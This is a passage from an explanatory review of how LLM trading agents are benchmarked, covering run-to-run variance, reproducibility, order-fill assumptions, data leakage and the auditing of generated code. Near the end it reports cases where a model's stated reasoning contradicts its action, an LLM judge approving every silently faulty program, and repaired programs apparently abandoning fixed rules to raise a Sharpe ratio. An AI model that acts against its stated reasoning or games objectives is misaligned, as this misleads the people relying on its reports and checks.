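Zhang and colleagues write that one early difference can cascade into entirely different later decisions, which is true of many agents. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's output becoming an action, which produces a new observation that goes into the next prompt. But the prompt in the bitcoin experiment, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, contained only market data. If it left out the model's holdings and earlier answers, buying in March could not have influenced what the model answered in April. The early difference would have affected only the account. The next time both runs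 answered BUY or both answered SELL, they would own the same thing again, though one would have more money.

### Is direct action an unsound test?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models are "fundamentally unreliable" when they trade by choosing actions, and that this undermines the benchmarks that test them this way. Their results show that a single run of a bare prompt is a poor measurement. The results don't establish that every direct-action test is unsound, because several features of this test made it less stable than it had to be.

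The model could only be fully invested in one very volatile asset or hold none of it, and it apparently had no information about its current position. Testers can easily tell a model what it owns, let it buy smaller amounts and have the software limit how often it trades. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues say that models keep switching between buying and selling even when the prompt asks for minimum holding periods, and they cite the appendix on the bitcoin experiment for details. But that experiment varied only the run and the temperature, so it provides no evidence about such instructions.

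Agents with a better setup can be much steadier. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveTrade*, had agents divide their money each day among 15 large American stocks and cash. Their starting instructions tell the tool-using agent to begin from its previous portfolio and avoid unnecessary trades. Some agents kept the same instructions throughout, while for others a second model rewrote the instructions every five trading days in light of the results. Kim and colleagues ran each version three times. These are the average returns and standard deviations with GPT-5-mini:

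| Agent | January 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, no tools | 1.89 ± 0.15% | −5.06 ± 0.66% | 4.15 ± 0.52% |
| Fixed instructions, with tools | 3.30 ± 0.17% | −4.71 ± 0.36% | 4.86 ± 0.56% |
| Rewritten instructions, no tools | 1.82 ± 0.64% | −7.58 ± 0.77% | 3.80 ± 0.76% |
| Rewritten strategy (EvolveStrategy) | 4.70 ± 1.84% | −6.85 ± 3.13% | 4.78 ± 1.07% |
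| Rewritten instructions, with tools (EvolveTrade) | 5.10 ± 0.72% | −6.60 ± 1.19% | 6.84 ± 0.70% |

In January, the two agents with fixed instructions were 1.4 points apart, and each had a standard deviation below 0.2, so a direct-action test could clearly separate them. It couldn't separate EvolveTrade from EvolveStrategy in April, when their averages were a quarter of a point apart and EvolveStrategy's standard deviation was over 3. The agents whose instructions changed were also less consistent than the fixed ones, as expected if early results feed into later prompts. This pattern is weaker with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model that Kim and colleagues used.

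These figures come from single months, and three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the differences between runs were independent from month to month, the standard deviation over a year would be about three and a half times as large. That would be between 0.6 and 2 percentage points for the fixed agent with tools, and about 11 for EvolveStrategy, based on its worst month. The ranges in the bitcoin experiment correspond to standard deviations of very roughly 10 to 20 points. So EvolveStrategy could vary nearly as much between runs as the steadier bitcoin traders, while the fixed agents were far more consistent. Stocks are less volatile than bitcoin, and a portfolio of 15 is less volatile still, so the setup probably explains more of this than the models do.

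Testers can also average over more runs. If each model's returns have a standard deviation of *s* and each model runs *n* times, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With *s* at 15 points, it takes 18 runs per model for a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error, and 72 runs for a 5-point difference. Eighteen runs of a year need about 6,600 one-word answers. Zhang and colleagues had each model write 5,865 programs in their main benchmark, so they could have collected that many answers. All the runs use the same year of bitcoin prices, however, so averaging more of them won't show whether a model suited that year by luck. An investor who runs the model only once also gets a single result rather than the average, so the results should include the spread as well as the mean.

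A good decision-maker may also act differently from run to run. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so two runs of a perfect player agree only a third of the time, and a test that rewarded consistency would give that player a low score. This applies less to the bitcoin experiment, where randomness couldn't improve the model's expected return because there was no opponent to outguess and the model's trades didn't move the price. Randomness may not have hurt the expected return much either, because tomorrow's bitcoin price is so hard to predict that BUY and HOLD were probably about equally sensible on many days. But all-or-nothing positions on such days guarantee a wide spread of returns, and most of the runs lost money.

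### What determinism does not cure

Deterministic serving makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt, but a small change to the prompt can still change the answer. A model could answer BUY in all of 1,000 runs when bitcoin closes at 100,000 dollars, and SELL in all of 1,000 runs when it closes at 100,010. The tester would record perfect agreement at both prices. In the Feynman example, batch-invariant kernels made every answer the same, which also removed the only sign that the model had been close to choosing differently.

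Zhang and colleagues are probably right that this sensitivity makes a model reverse its decisions from one day to the next. But it can't by itself explain why their runs differed, because every run received the same prices. The runs differed because small differences in the arithmetic or the random draws led to different trades when the model's options were nearly tied.

Sensitivity to small changes in the prompt matters more in live contests, where two models, or two copies of one model, rarely see exactly the same prompt. In Alpha Arena, a call that arrived a few seconds late would have contained slightly different prices. Testers can measure the effect by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as rounding prices to the nearest dollar or reordering the indicators, and counting how many decisions change. Once a server is deterministic, repeating the same prompt produces the same output,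 so testers learn more by using those extra runs for altered prompts.

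## Reproducibility: what running fixed code settles and what it leaves open

A strategy program runs without the model that wrote it, so a busy server or randomness in the model's output can no longer change its trades. Zhang and colleagues call their backtest results "fully reproducible" for this reason. They are right if reproducing a result means running the same program again. But researchers may also want to have the model write the program again, rebuild the whole test, or rerun the test on other prices.

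### Four kinds of repetition

| What a researcher repeats | What stays the same | What can still change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same program | Program and prices | Software, random seeds, different versions of the data |
| Asking the same model for a program | Prompt, prices and engine | The new program |
| Building the test from its published description | Whatever the description specifies | Missing or contradictory settings, and models that have changed |
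| Running the programs on new prices | Programs and engine | The market |

Rerunning a program only checks the arithmetic. Asking the model for a new program shows how much the first score depended on luck, and rebuilding the test from the researchers' description shows whether other people can get the same result. Testing the strategies on new prices shows whether they work outside the test period.

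Direct-action tests can also pass the first check. If testers keep a list of the model's trades, anyone can apply those trades to the same prices and get the same return. Unlike the list, a program can also trade on any other prices in the right format, so researchers can change the period, the asset or the trading costs and see the effect without calling the model again. This is probably the biggest practical advantage of fixed code.

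Even the first kind of repetition requires the data, random seeds and software to stay the same. Seeds matter little in *AlphaForgeBench*, because the prompt's list of permitted functions contains no random-number generator. The list does include Python's date library, so a program could read today's date and behave differently on another day, though such a program would be unusual.

Differences in the data are a more realistic problem. Anyone can download the stock prices from Yahoo Finance for free, but two people may get different versions. For example, Nvidia split each of its shares into ten in June 2024. If the prices aren't adjusted for the split, the stock appears to lose 90% of its value overnight, and a program that buys after large falls would buy it.

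The software used to run a program can change its decision when a price is very close to a threshold. On day 3 of the six-day example, the close and the mean of the last three closes are both exactly 101, so the "at or above" program stays invested. A library that adds the numbers in a different way might return a mean of 101.00000000000001, which would make the same program sell.

### Where the variation comes from

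A program's score depends on the query, on what the model happened to write, and on what happened during the run. Write *Y* for the Sharpe ratio from run *e* of program *g* for query *q*. Then

$$Y_{qge} = \mu + T_q + G_{qg} + E_{qge},$$

where μ is the model's average, *T* is the effect of the task, *G* is the effect of the particular program and *E* is the effect of the particular run. If these effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

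$$\sigma_Y^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2.$$

When a model chooses its own actions, it writes no program, so all the randomness in its answers belongs to the execution term, σ<sub>E</sub>². Running fixed code makes that term zero under the conditions above, but the randomness in how the model writes the code remains in the generation term, σ<sub>G</sub>².

Zhang and colleagues report that, across the 633 queries based on real strategies, each model's Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.26 to 0.28. Among the five programs a model wrote for the same query, the standard deviation was "typically an order of magnitude smaller", or about 0.03. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, differences between queries account for about 99% of the variance and differences between programs for the same query for about 1%. Within a query, the standard deviation was typically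 below 2 percentage points for annual returns and 1 to 3 points for maximum drawdown.

Given these figures, a model's average would hardly change if someone repeated the whole test, even though the individual programs would vary. With 3,165 programs per model, the standard error from generation is about 0.03/√3165, or 0.0005. The word "typically" allows for some queries where one word makes a large difference, as in the six-day example.

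However, comparing the variation from generation with the spread between queries makes that variation look small. If the benchmark included more bad strategies, its scores would spread further apart and the share due to generation would shrink, even though no model had become more consistent. Whether the variation from generation is small enough to compare models depends instead on the gaps between the models.

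Zhang and colleagues also contrast these small differences with the large ones in direct trading, but the two tests average over very different amounts of data. In the bitcoin experiment, each return came from one asset in one year, and the standard deviation between runs was very roughly 10 to 20 points. The programs ran for five years on seven assets. If a model traded seven such assets directly for five years, and its errors were independent, the standard deviation of its average annual return would be

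$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{35}} \approx 1.7 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{20}{\sqrt{35}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}.$$

That is not far from the programs' figure of under 2 points, assuming that figure also describes averages over the seven assets. Some of the apparent steadiness of generated code may therefore come from averaging. Checking this would require a direct-action test on the same assets and years.

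### What temperature changes

For the 270 constructed queries, Zhang and colleagues report near-identical results at temperatures of zero and 0.7 "across models, metrics, and difficulty levels", with Sharpe ratios that differ by less than 0.008. Each model's overall average stays within that limit, but their results for individual difficulty levels include larger differences. The table gives the change in Sharpe ratio when the temperature rises from zero to 0.7.

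| Model | Level 1: translate a rule | Level 2: fill in the gaps | Level 3: design a strategy | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.015 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.002 | +0.005 | −0.025 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.000 | +0.022 | −0.001 | +0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.002 | +0.028 | −0.029 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.001 | +0.018 | −0.014 | +0.002 |
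| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.000 | +0.021 | +0.001 | +0.007 |

Temperature made almost no difference at level 1, where the query contains every rule. At level 2, five models scored higher at 0.7 and Claude's score stayed the same. At level 3, four models scored lower and the other two barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro gained at level 2 and lost almost exactly as much at level 3, so its average barely changed.

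A change of 0.03 is small for a model with a Sharpe ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, but it is too large to be due to chance if programs vary as little as Zhang and colleagues say. With 90 queries per level and a standard deviation of 0.03 between programs for the same query, the standard error of the change would be 0.002 to 0.004, depending on whether the five programs at temperature zero are nearly identical. A change of 0.028 would be within two standard errors only if the standard deviation were at least 0.12.

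So either programs for open-ended queries vary by much more than the typical figure, or temperature changes the kind of strategy that models write. The second seems more likely, because the strategies' volatility changed in the same pattern. At temperature 0.7, all six models wrote less volatile strategies at level 3, while at level 2 five wrote more volatile ones and the volatility of Claude's stayed the same. Perhaps the programs spent more time in cash at level 3 and less at level 2.

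Equal averages wouldn't show that individual programs agree. Suppose a model's programs for two queries have Sharpe ratios of 0.2 and 0.8 at temperature zero, and 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 0.7. The average is 0.5 both times, but the program for each query has changed. A better test would count the days on which two programs for the same query hold the same position. Zhang and colleagues compared models day by day when the models traded directly, but their main evidence that generated code is stable comes from scores.

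They also call stability across temperatures "a distinctive advantage of the code-generation paradigm". Their bitcoin experiment doesn't support this. When they combined each model's five runs at each temperature, GPT-5.2's decisions at temperatures 0 and 0.7 matched 93% of the time and Claude's 82%. Only Gemini 3 Pro's decisions changed a lot, matching 55% of the time. They conclude that temperature had little effect on the results of GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok. Averaging hides differences between runs in both kinds of test.

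### Rebuilding the test from the paper

*AlphaForgeBench* gives two different trading costs, 0.1% in the main text and zero in the appendix, so anyone rebuilding it has to choose one. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for both, that the choice isolates the quality of the trading signals. A cost of 0.1% would take away about a fifth of a typical program's annual return. It would probably leave most of the ranking of the six models unchanged, because they traded about equally often.

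Position sizes are also unclear. The prompt lets a program invest half its money, and some hard queries at level 1 require this. But the descriptions of the engine allow a program to hold only the asset or only cash. Two people could therefore run the same program and interpret "0.5" differently.

The formula for annual returns causes a further problem for bitcoin and ether. It assumes 252 trading days a year, but cryptocurrencies trade every day, and the data contain 365 prices a year. If a bitcoin strategy doubles its money in five years, it earns 14.9% a year. The published formula, taken literally, gives

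$$2^{252/1826} - 1 \approx 10.0\%.$$

This affects all models in the same way, so it can't favour one model on bitcoin, but a careful researcher who uses 365 days will get different numbers. Zhang and colleagues promise to publish their queries, engine and analysis scripts once the paper is accepted. Anyone with the engine could then resolve these questions by reading it, and could run the fixed programs in the same way.

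Rebuilding the test also requires the same models, which companies change or withdraw. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) warns that none of the study's five model names identifies a fixed version, so nobody can collect exactly the same replies again. Xue therefore publishes the result of every run, which lets anyone recompute the rankings without calling a model. Researchers who test generated code can also publish the programs, which would still run after the models are gone.

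### How the engine fills orders

Even a complete description contains assumptions that another researcher might reasonably change. Many backtests assume that every order goes through immediately, in full, at the closing price. In a real market, an order may take time, fill only partly or move the price. Xue tested whether such assumptions change only the returns or also the ranking.

The study compared 12 trading policies. In five, a language model gave each asset a signal between −1 and 1 at every step, and shared software turned the signals into orders. The other seven were classical rules, such as buying and holding or following recent price rises. All 12 traded the same simulated prices for two assets and made 12 decisions in each run. Xue used three kinds of market, ten price paths for each, and six sets of assumptions about orders. Xue also added 302 runs to measure random variation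 in the models' answers, for a total of 2,462.

In the near-ideal setting, orders filled immediately at almost the closing price. In the default setting they filled one step later and at a worse price. Leaving out a small commission, a buyer paid

$$p_{\text{paid}} = p_{\text{close}} \left( 1 + \frac{\text{spread}}{2} + 0.0002 + \kappa\,\frac{q}{V} + 0.1 \times \frac{\text{high}-\text{low}}{p_{\text{close}}} \right).$$

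The spread is the gap between the prices for buyers and sellers, *q*/*V* is the order's share of the trading volume, and κ determines how far a large order moves the price. The last term makes trading more expensive when prices swing widely. For example, if a stock closes at 100 after moving within a range of 2, and the spread is 0.2%, a buyer placing a small order pays about 100.32. The default setting had no spread, but some of the harsher settings did.

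Xue compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of policies. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones are close to 0. These are the results for the near-ideal and default settings:

| Simulated market | Tau for Sharpe rankings | Tau for total-return rankings |
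|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| High volatility | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Sudden jumps | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Of the 66 pairs among the twelve policies, 60 kept their relative ranking in the calm market, but only 40 did in the volatile one. In the volatile market, the top five policies with near-ideal orders were all classical rules. In the default setting, all five language models moved up and four entered the top five, with DeepSeek V4 Pro rising from ninth place to second. The two rankings would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether classical rules beat language models.

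The Sharpe ranking changed more than the return ranking because each Sharpe ratio came from only 12 returns. Delaying an order by one step may hardly affect the final balance, but it can change one or two of the returns and therefore their standard deviation. Several policies also had very similar scores, so small changes reordered them.

The figure of 0.21 comes from an extreme case, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.52. With 11 of the policies, tau rose from 0.24 for two assets to 0.85 for ten. When Xue ran the seven classical rules on real prices of eight funds and bitcoin, tau was between 0.71 and 0.90. *AlphaForgeBench* is probably less sensitive than the two-asset test, because it calculates each Sharpe ratio from five years of daily returns. But even the higher figures mean that some policies change rank, which matters when their scores are close.

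Xue recommends rerunning every policy under at least one other plausible set of assumptions and reporting how closely the rankings agree. Subtracting an estimated cost from each score is not enough, because a policy's costs and the share of its orders that went through explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking.

Testing how trading assumptions affect a ranking is easier with generated code. When a language model chooses the actions, a different fill changes its portfolio, which changes the next prompt and possibly the next decision. In one of Xue's comparisons, tau was 0.56 when the software replayed recorded decisions under the new assumptions and 0.44 when the model decided again. Programs in *AlphaForgeBench* don't receive their position or cash, so they give the same signals whatever happens to their orders. Zhang and colleagues could therefore run all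 their programs with both trading costs and a one-day delay, and any change in the ranking would come from the assumptions alone.

### Past prices or live ones

Anyone can rerun a test on past prices, but the model may have learned about those prices in training. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Travel is Cheating*, call this "time travel" and avoid it with DeepFund, a live test. Nine models each managed $100,000 from 17 March to 17 April 2025, trading five large American stocks. Eight lost money, and the ninth, Grok 3 mini, gained 1.1%. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 6.9% over the same period.

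The US announced heavy tariffs that month, and share prices then fell sharply. Grok had initially kept about 60% of its money in cash, while DeepSeek-V3 had invested nearly 90% and lost 5.7%. Holding cash may have been prudent or just lucky, and nobody can rerun the month with different news to find out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a short, volatile period could favour particular approaches.

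Short tests also give very imprecise Sharpe ratios. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√(years), which is about 3.2 for the 24 trading days of DeepFund and 0.45 for the five years of *AlphaForgeBench*. Models that trade on the same days share some of the same random market movements, so comparisons between them are more precise than these figures. But a strategy's score could be very different in another period. The division of variance into task, generation and execution does not capture this variation, because every program ran on the same five years.

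A live test can't be repeated later, but testers can run several copies of each model at the same time. Li and colleagues recorded 1,080 trading decisions, one per day for each of nine models on each of five stocks over 24 days, so each model ran only once. The entire evaluation cost about $100, and a few more copies of each model would have shown how much of the difference between Grok and DeepSeek came from random variation in their answers.

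Another approach is to use only past prices from after a model's training. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, point out that the usable period then shrinks with every new model, and that models with different training dates can't share a long period. They hide the identity of the data instead. In their test, models trade stocks from the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, using only prices, volumes and figures calculated from them. The software can replace company codes with labels such as "asset_0006", dates with day numbers, or both.

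To test how much stock codes alone influence a model, Zhu and colleagues gave StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash its account information and a list of stocks, but no market data. The model traded and lost 0.16% when the list showed real codes, but kept everything in cash when the list showed anonymous labels. When it had both real codes and prices, it justified purchases with facts that weren't in the data, for example by calling the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader".

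To test whether masking hid the stock and date, ten models tried to identify both in 200 samples of masked data. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and none got both the stock and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time. Masking therefore makes it possible to test all models on the same past period and repeat the test later.

It is less clear that memory improved the returns. With tools for looking up market data, Step-3.5-Flash had a median return of −2.11% when it could see codes and dates and −1.83% when it couldn't. With a fixed table of data, the figures were −3.61% and −3.76%. For this model, memory changed the reasons for trading much more than the results. Zhu and colleagues ran the full comparison only on this model, so memory might still help some others considerably.

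Masking also can't remove general hindsight, which affects models that write programs too. A model that has learned what worked in 2024 can apply the lesson to "asset_0006" without recognising the company. Because masking hides the news, a masked test can't measure how well a model reacts to events. *PortBench* (2026), a test of portfolio management, therefore has a live mode as well as a historical one, but its live run in July 2026 covered only 12 trading days.

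Generated code can combine the advantages of both kinds of data. Researchers can publish a program today and later run it on the following year's prices, which didn't exist yet when the model wrote the program. Once the year is over, anyone can repeat the test as often as they like without access to the model, which its maker may have withdrawn by then. But the test takes a year, and even then the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1 and newer models have probably replaced the one tested.

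## Auditability: what can be learned by reading and running the program

Other people can inspect and rerun a published program. Generated code makes the rule behind a decision easy to find, but it is harder to check that the rule is the right one, for instance the one a client asked for. In one experiment, a language model read 175 trading programs that did not behave as the client had requested, and approved all of them.

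### What an audit can establish

Zhang and colleagues call their approach "white-box", which is true of the program but not of the model that wrote it. If a program buys when the RSI is below 30, a reader can see that rule but not why the model chose 30, and the model might choose 35 if asked again. A bank that plans to run the program only needs to know what it does, but a researcher who wants to know how the model makes decisions learns much less from reading it.

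Auditability also differs from having a truthful explanation, because a model's stated reasons don't control what it does next the way a line such as `if rsi < 30` controls a program. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied this in a poker simulator that provides a reference action for every decision. In about a third of the errors by Anthropic's Claude Haiku that Wang could interpret, the model restated its rule and estimated the inputs correctly, but then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. Almost all of these mistakes were on the cautious side. The share was only 8% for a DeepSeek model.

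A log of actions is a reliable record of what happened, but many different rules could have produced it. In the six-day example, the "at or above" program bought on day 1 and never sold. A buy-and-hold rule would have left the same log. The two rules differ only when the price falls below its recent average, which didn't happen in those six days.

An auditor who has a trading program's code can invent a series of prices in which the stock loses a third of its value, run the program on it and see when it sells, without waiting for a real fall. They can also compare two programs line by line.

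Some errors are much easier to see in code than in trades. *SysTradeBench* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2026), the benchmark in which models build, test and patch trading systems, reports programs containing the instruction `df.shift(-1)`. This moves every value in a table up by one row, so that today's row contains tomorrow's price. A reader can find this error in seconds by searching the code for a negative shift, but someone who saw only the trades could mistake its effects for excellent judgement.

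### Predicting a program's moves

If a strategy is explicit, a reader should be able to predict what it will do. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested this with card games in *GENSTRAT*. Their software generates new two-player betting games similar to poker, so that models can't have memorised the best strategy. Language models wrote complete strategies for these games in a small special-purpose language. The programs could use only what a player could see, and could include random choices. Shadarevian and colleagues also generated a step-by-step description of each program in plain English.

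Independent readers used these descriptions to predict the programs' moves. For 100 programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, they were right in all 755 sampled situations. If the situations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/755} \approx 0.4\%.$$

However, that is only seven or eight situations per program, so a mistake in a rarely used branch could have gone unnoticed. The small language also limited how complicated the strategies could be. The result is good evidence that short, structured programs are predictable, but it doesn't extend to several hundred lines of Python.

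Shadarevian and colleagues then tested whether players could use this information. In the disclosed version, a model playing against a program received both the code and the English description. The hidden version used the same cards but gave the model neither. Disclosure improved the model's result by an average of 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

On five games, the researchers could also calculate the best and worst possible replies to each program. If *v* is what a player earned, they define its efficiency as

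$$E = \frac{v - v_{\text{worst}}}{v_{\text{best}} - v_{\text{worst}}}.$$

| Player | Efficiency, program hidden | Efficiency, program disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Figures slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The two stronger models found almost the best possible replies once they could read their opponent's strategy. Llama, an older and weaker model, played no better on these games with the same information, although the intervals around its scores are wide. How auditable a program is therefore depends partly on the reader.

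In the hidden version, players couldn't have worked out their opponent's strategy by watching it act, because each match lasted one deal and they had no memory of earlier matches. An auditor with a long record of actions might do much better.

### Reconstructing a program from its actions

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an investigator can learn about a program from its actions alone. The researchers hid the code of 75 programs that language models had written for the CodeClash tournament, covering five games. Twelve language models acted as investigators. In each of five rounds, an investigator received records of 20 games between the hidden program and various opponents, could write up to five opponents designed to provoke revealing moves, and then submitted a program meant to behave like the hidden one.

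The researchers ran each reconstruction on situations from games it had not seen and compared its actions with those of the hidden program. The distance between two actions runs from 0 to 1, so that in poker a bet of 90 chips counts as close to a bet of 100 and far from folding. The average distance over *T* moves is

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d(\hat a_t, a_t),$$

where *a* is the hidden program's action and *â* is the reconstruction's. Every investigator started from the same simple program, at distance *D*<sub>0</sub>. Its score is the share of that distance it eliminated in its best round:

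$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}.$$

Scores ranged from 34% for the weakest model to 72% for GPT-5. In one game of BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food on a grid, GPT-5 noted that the hidden program had moved its snake up when a simple food-chasing rule would have moved it left. It inferred that the program avoids unsafe squares, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves when two routes are equally short. Someone with the source code could have read the tie-breaking rule directly.

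Complete recovery was rare. No model closed at least 99% of the distance for more than 7 of the 75 programs. Scoring each model's best round also makes the results look better, since 16% to 55% of reconstructions, depending on the model, ended up worse than an earlier version.

Better investigators recover more, so these scores are not an upper limit on what can be learned from the actions. GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 with minimal tools and little reasoning to 0.08 when it used OpenAI's Codex coding tool and reasoned for longer. Writing special opponents reduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20, but made little or no difference for several other models. Weaker models often wrote an opponent that stood still, which provokes little behavior to learn from.

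Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether an imperfect reconstruction of a program, based on a record of its actions, is useful. Five models tried to write programs that would beat the hidden ones. Each model's programs won least often when the model had only the rules of the game, more often when it had a reconstruction, and most often when it had the true source code.

No amount of reasoning can recover everything that is missing. If a program has a rule for a situation that never arose, its actions contain no trace of the rule, and two different programs can behave identically in every recorded game. The hidden programs were also fixed, whereas a language model that chooses its own actions may answer differently when it sees the same situation twice, which would make its behaviour harder to reconstruct.

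### A stop that never stops

These are good reasons to use code when an auditor wants to know what the rule is, but the rule may not be the one somebody asked for. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) studies programs that run without raising an error but carry out the wrong strategy. One of the errors it reports concerns the stop-loss.

Suppose a trader asks for a program that sells if the price falls 5% below what they paid. The first version here stores the purchase price, and the second contains the error.

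```python
# Correct: 5% below the purchase price
if just_bought:
    state["entry"] = close
stop = 0.95 * state["entry"]

# Wrong: 5% below the latest close
stop = 0.95 * close
```

Both versions set a stop for the next bar (the next interval in the price data). In this simplified example, they buy at 100 and sell at the closing price if it is below the stop.

| Bar | Close | Correct stop | Correct program | Wrong stop | Wrong program |
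|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | buys | – | buys |
| 2 | 98 | 95.0 | holds | 95.0 | holds |
| 3 | 96 | 95.0 | holds | 93.1 | holds |
| 4 | 94 | 95.0 | sells | 91.2 | holds |
| 5 | 91 | – | in cash | 89.3 | holds |
| 6 | 88 | – | in cash | 86.5 | holds |

The correct program loses 6%, while the wrong one is down 12% after six bars and still holding its position, because its stop moves down with the price. It will sell only if the price drops more than 5% in a single bar, so a slow decline could wipe out most of the account.

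The wrong program doesn't look broken, since it runs, trades, and contains a stop-loss with the right percentage. If the price recovers to 110, it earns more than the correct program, so checking the profit could make the error look like an improvement. If the price only rises, the two programs make identical trades. An auditor who suspects the problem can expose it by running the program on an invented slow decline like this one.

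### How common silent errors are

To measure such errors at scale, Wang and colleagues generated 800 strategies by combining building blocks such as entry signals, position sizes and stop-losses. A language model rewrote each strategy as a message of 40 to 120 words in traders' slang. The tested models then had to turn each message back into a program. An engine ran this program and the original strategy on the same two years of bitcoin prices, at 15-minute intervals, and compared their positions.

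The main score counts only active bars, on which at least one of the two programs holds a position or wants to:

$$\text{ActionMatch} = \frac{\text{active bars on which both want the same position}}{\text{all active bars}}.$$

In the stop-loss example, the programs agree after bars 1 to 3 and disagree after bars 4 to 6, so the score is 50%. Wang and colleagues call a program a silent failure if it runs but scores below 90%. They ran five models on the same 200 strategies:

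| Model | Average match, programs that ran | Exact copies of the behaviour | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.9% | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.5% | 8.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 42.0% | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 18.1% | 0.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 33.0% |

The Qwen models have fewer silent failures than Haiku only because many of their programs crashed. Opus 5.5 is far better than the others, but more than a quarter of its programs still traded differently from the instructions in the message.

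The errors mostly come from writing the code, not from misreading the message. In a second version of the test, the weaker models also received a menu of the building blocks and had to identify which ones the message described. In 1,767 cases the model identified the whole strategy correctly and wrote a program that ran, but 79.2% of these programs differed from the original on more than 10% of active bars. A trader who asked the model to confirm its understanding would not have caught these errors.

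These figures may overstate how often the models make serious mistakes. A program that misses one entry may hold the wrong position for hundreds of bars, so a small error can produce a low score. Some of the messages may have been ambiguous, and randomly combined strategies are often stranger than the ones people use. On the other hand, Opus 5.5 helped write the reference library and its conventions, which might have given it an advantage.

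Memory is one source of difficulty. Across all 800 strategies, GPT-5.4-mini's average match fell from 67% for those that had to store information for the shortest time to 47% for those that had to store it longest. Opus 5.5 showed no such pattern on its 200. Programs in *AlphaForgeBench* can't store a purchase price, so they can't contain the stop-loss error and are probably easier to check than programs traders would use in practice.

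### What the usual checks catch

Most benchmarks check generated programs in stages. Khoroshilov and colleagues test whether a program compiles, runs, makes a trade and satisfies a language model judge. The early stages help locate the problem. With a single attempt, 98.1% of programs by Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B compiled, but only 23.1% ran. Almost all of Claude Opus 4.6's programs ran, but 77.2% made a trade, which was its largest drop between stages.

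None of these early checks can detect the faulty stop-loss, so catching it depends on the judge. The judge's high approval rate could mean either that the programs were right or that the judge was lenient. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the same judge, with the same instructions, programs that Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini had written for the 200 strategies.

| Author of the program | Faithful programs approved | Silent failures approved | Programs rejected |
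|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 145 | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 120 | 0 |

The judge approved all 363 programs, including the 175 silent failures. It did reject all seven programs in a control test that paired a message with code for a different kind of strategy, so it could recognise the wrong strategy but not a faulty version of the right one. As a result, it gave a perfect score both to a model whose programs were faithful 73% of the time and to one whose programs were faithful 26% of the time.

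The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which is much older than Opus 5.5, and it only read the code. A newer model that could also run the program on invented prices might catch many of these errors. But judges that mainly read code are still in use. *QuantCode Model* (2026), a follow-up on training models for this task, counts a program as successful if it runs, trades and passes a judge's review. It uses the same criteria to decide which programs are suitable as training examples, so if the judge misses silent errors, a model could be trained on programs that contain them.

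Cao and colleagues use stricter automatic checks. Seventeen models had to write programs for 12 strategies, along with a structured summary of each strategy and a log of every signal, order and position. The programs had to pass six gates:

- the output can be parsed;
- it contains the required fields;
- the program runs;
- it gives the same trades with different random seeds;
- it doesn't use future prices;
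- its log is at least 95% complete.

Cao and colleagues report that 78.4% of submissions parsed and 61.8% passed every gate. Their results for individual models imply that about 84% parsed, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but many programs clearly parsed and then failed a later gate. Programs that had passed every gate still crashed in 18 of 235 later tests on short samples of prices.

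The faulty stop-loss would pass all six gates. It would also produce a complete and accurate log, which would record a stop of 93.1 on bar 3 without any sign that it should have been 95. When models repair a program, *SysTradeBench* also limits them to changing 50 lines and uses software to compare the program's actions with the expected ones in a few small scenarios. The comparison would catch the stop-loss error if one of the scenarios contained a slow decline.

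Even these safeguards may have missed a change of strategy. Three models repeatedly repaired their trading programs but weren't allowed to change the strategy's rules. After the second round of repairs, each program made one trade and lost 4.6%. After the third, when the feedback also included a request for a higher Sharpe ratio, each made 12 trades and gained 22.2%. Unless the test data changed, at least one of these two versions of each program can't have followed the fixed rules.

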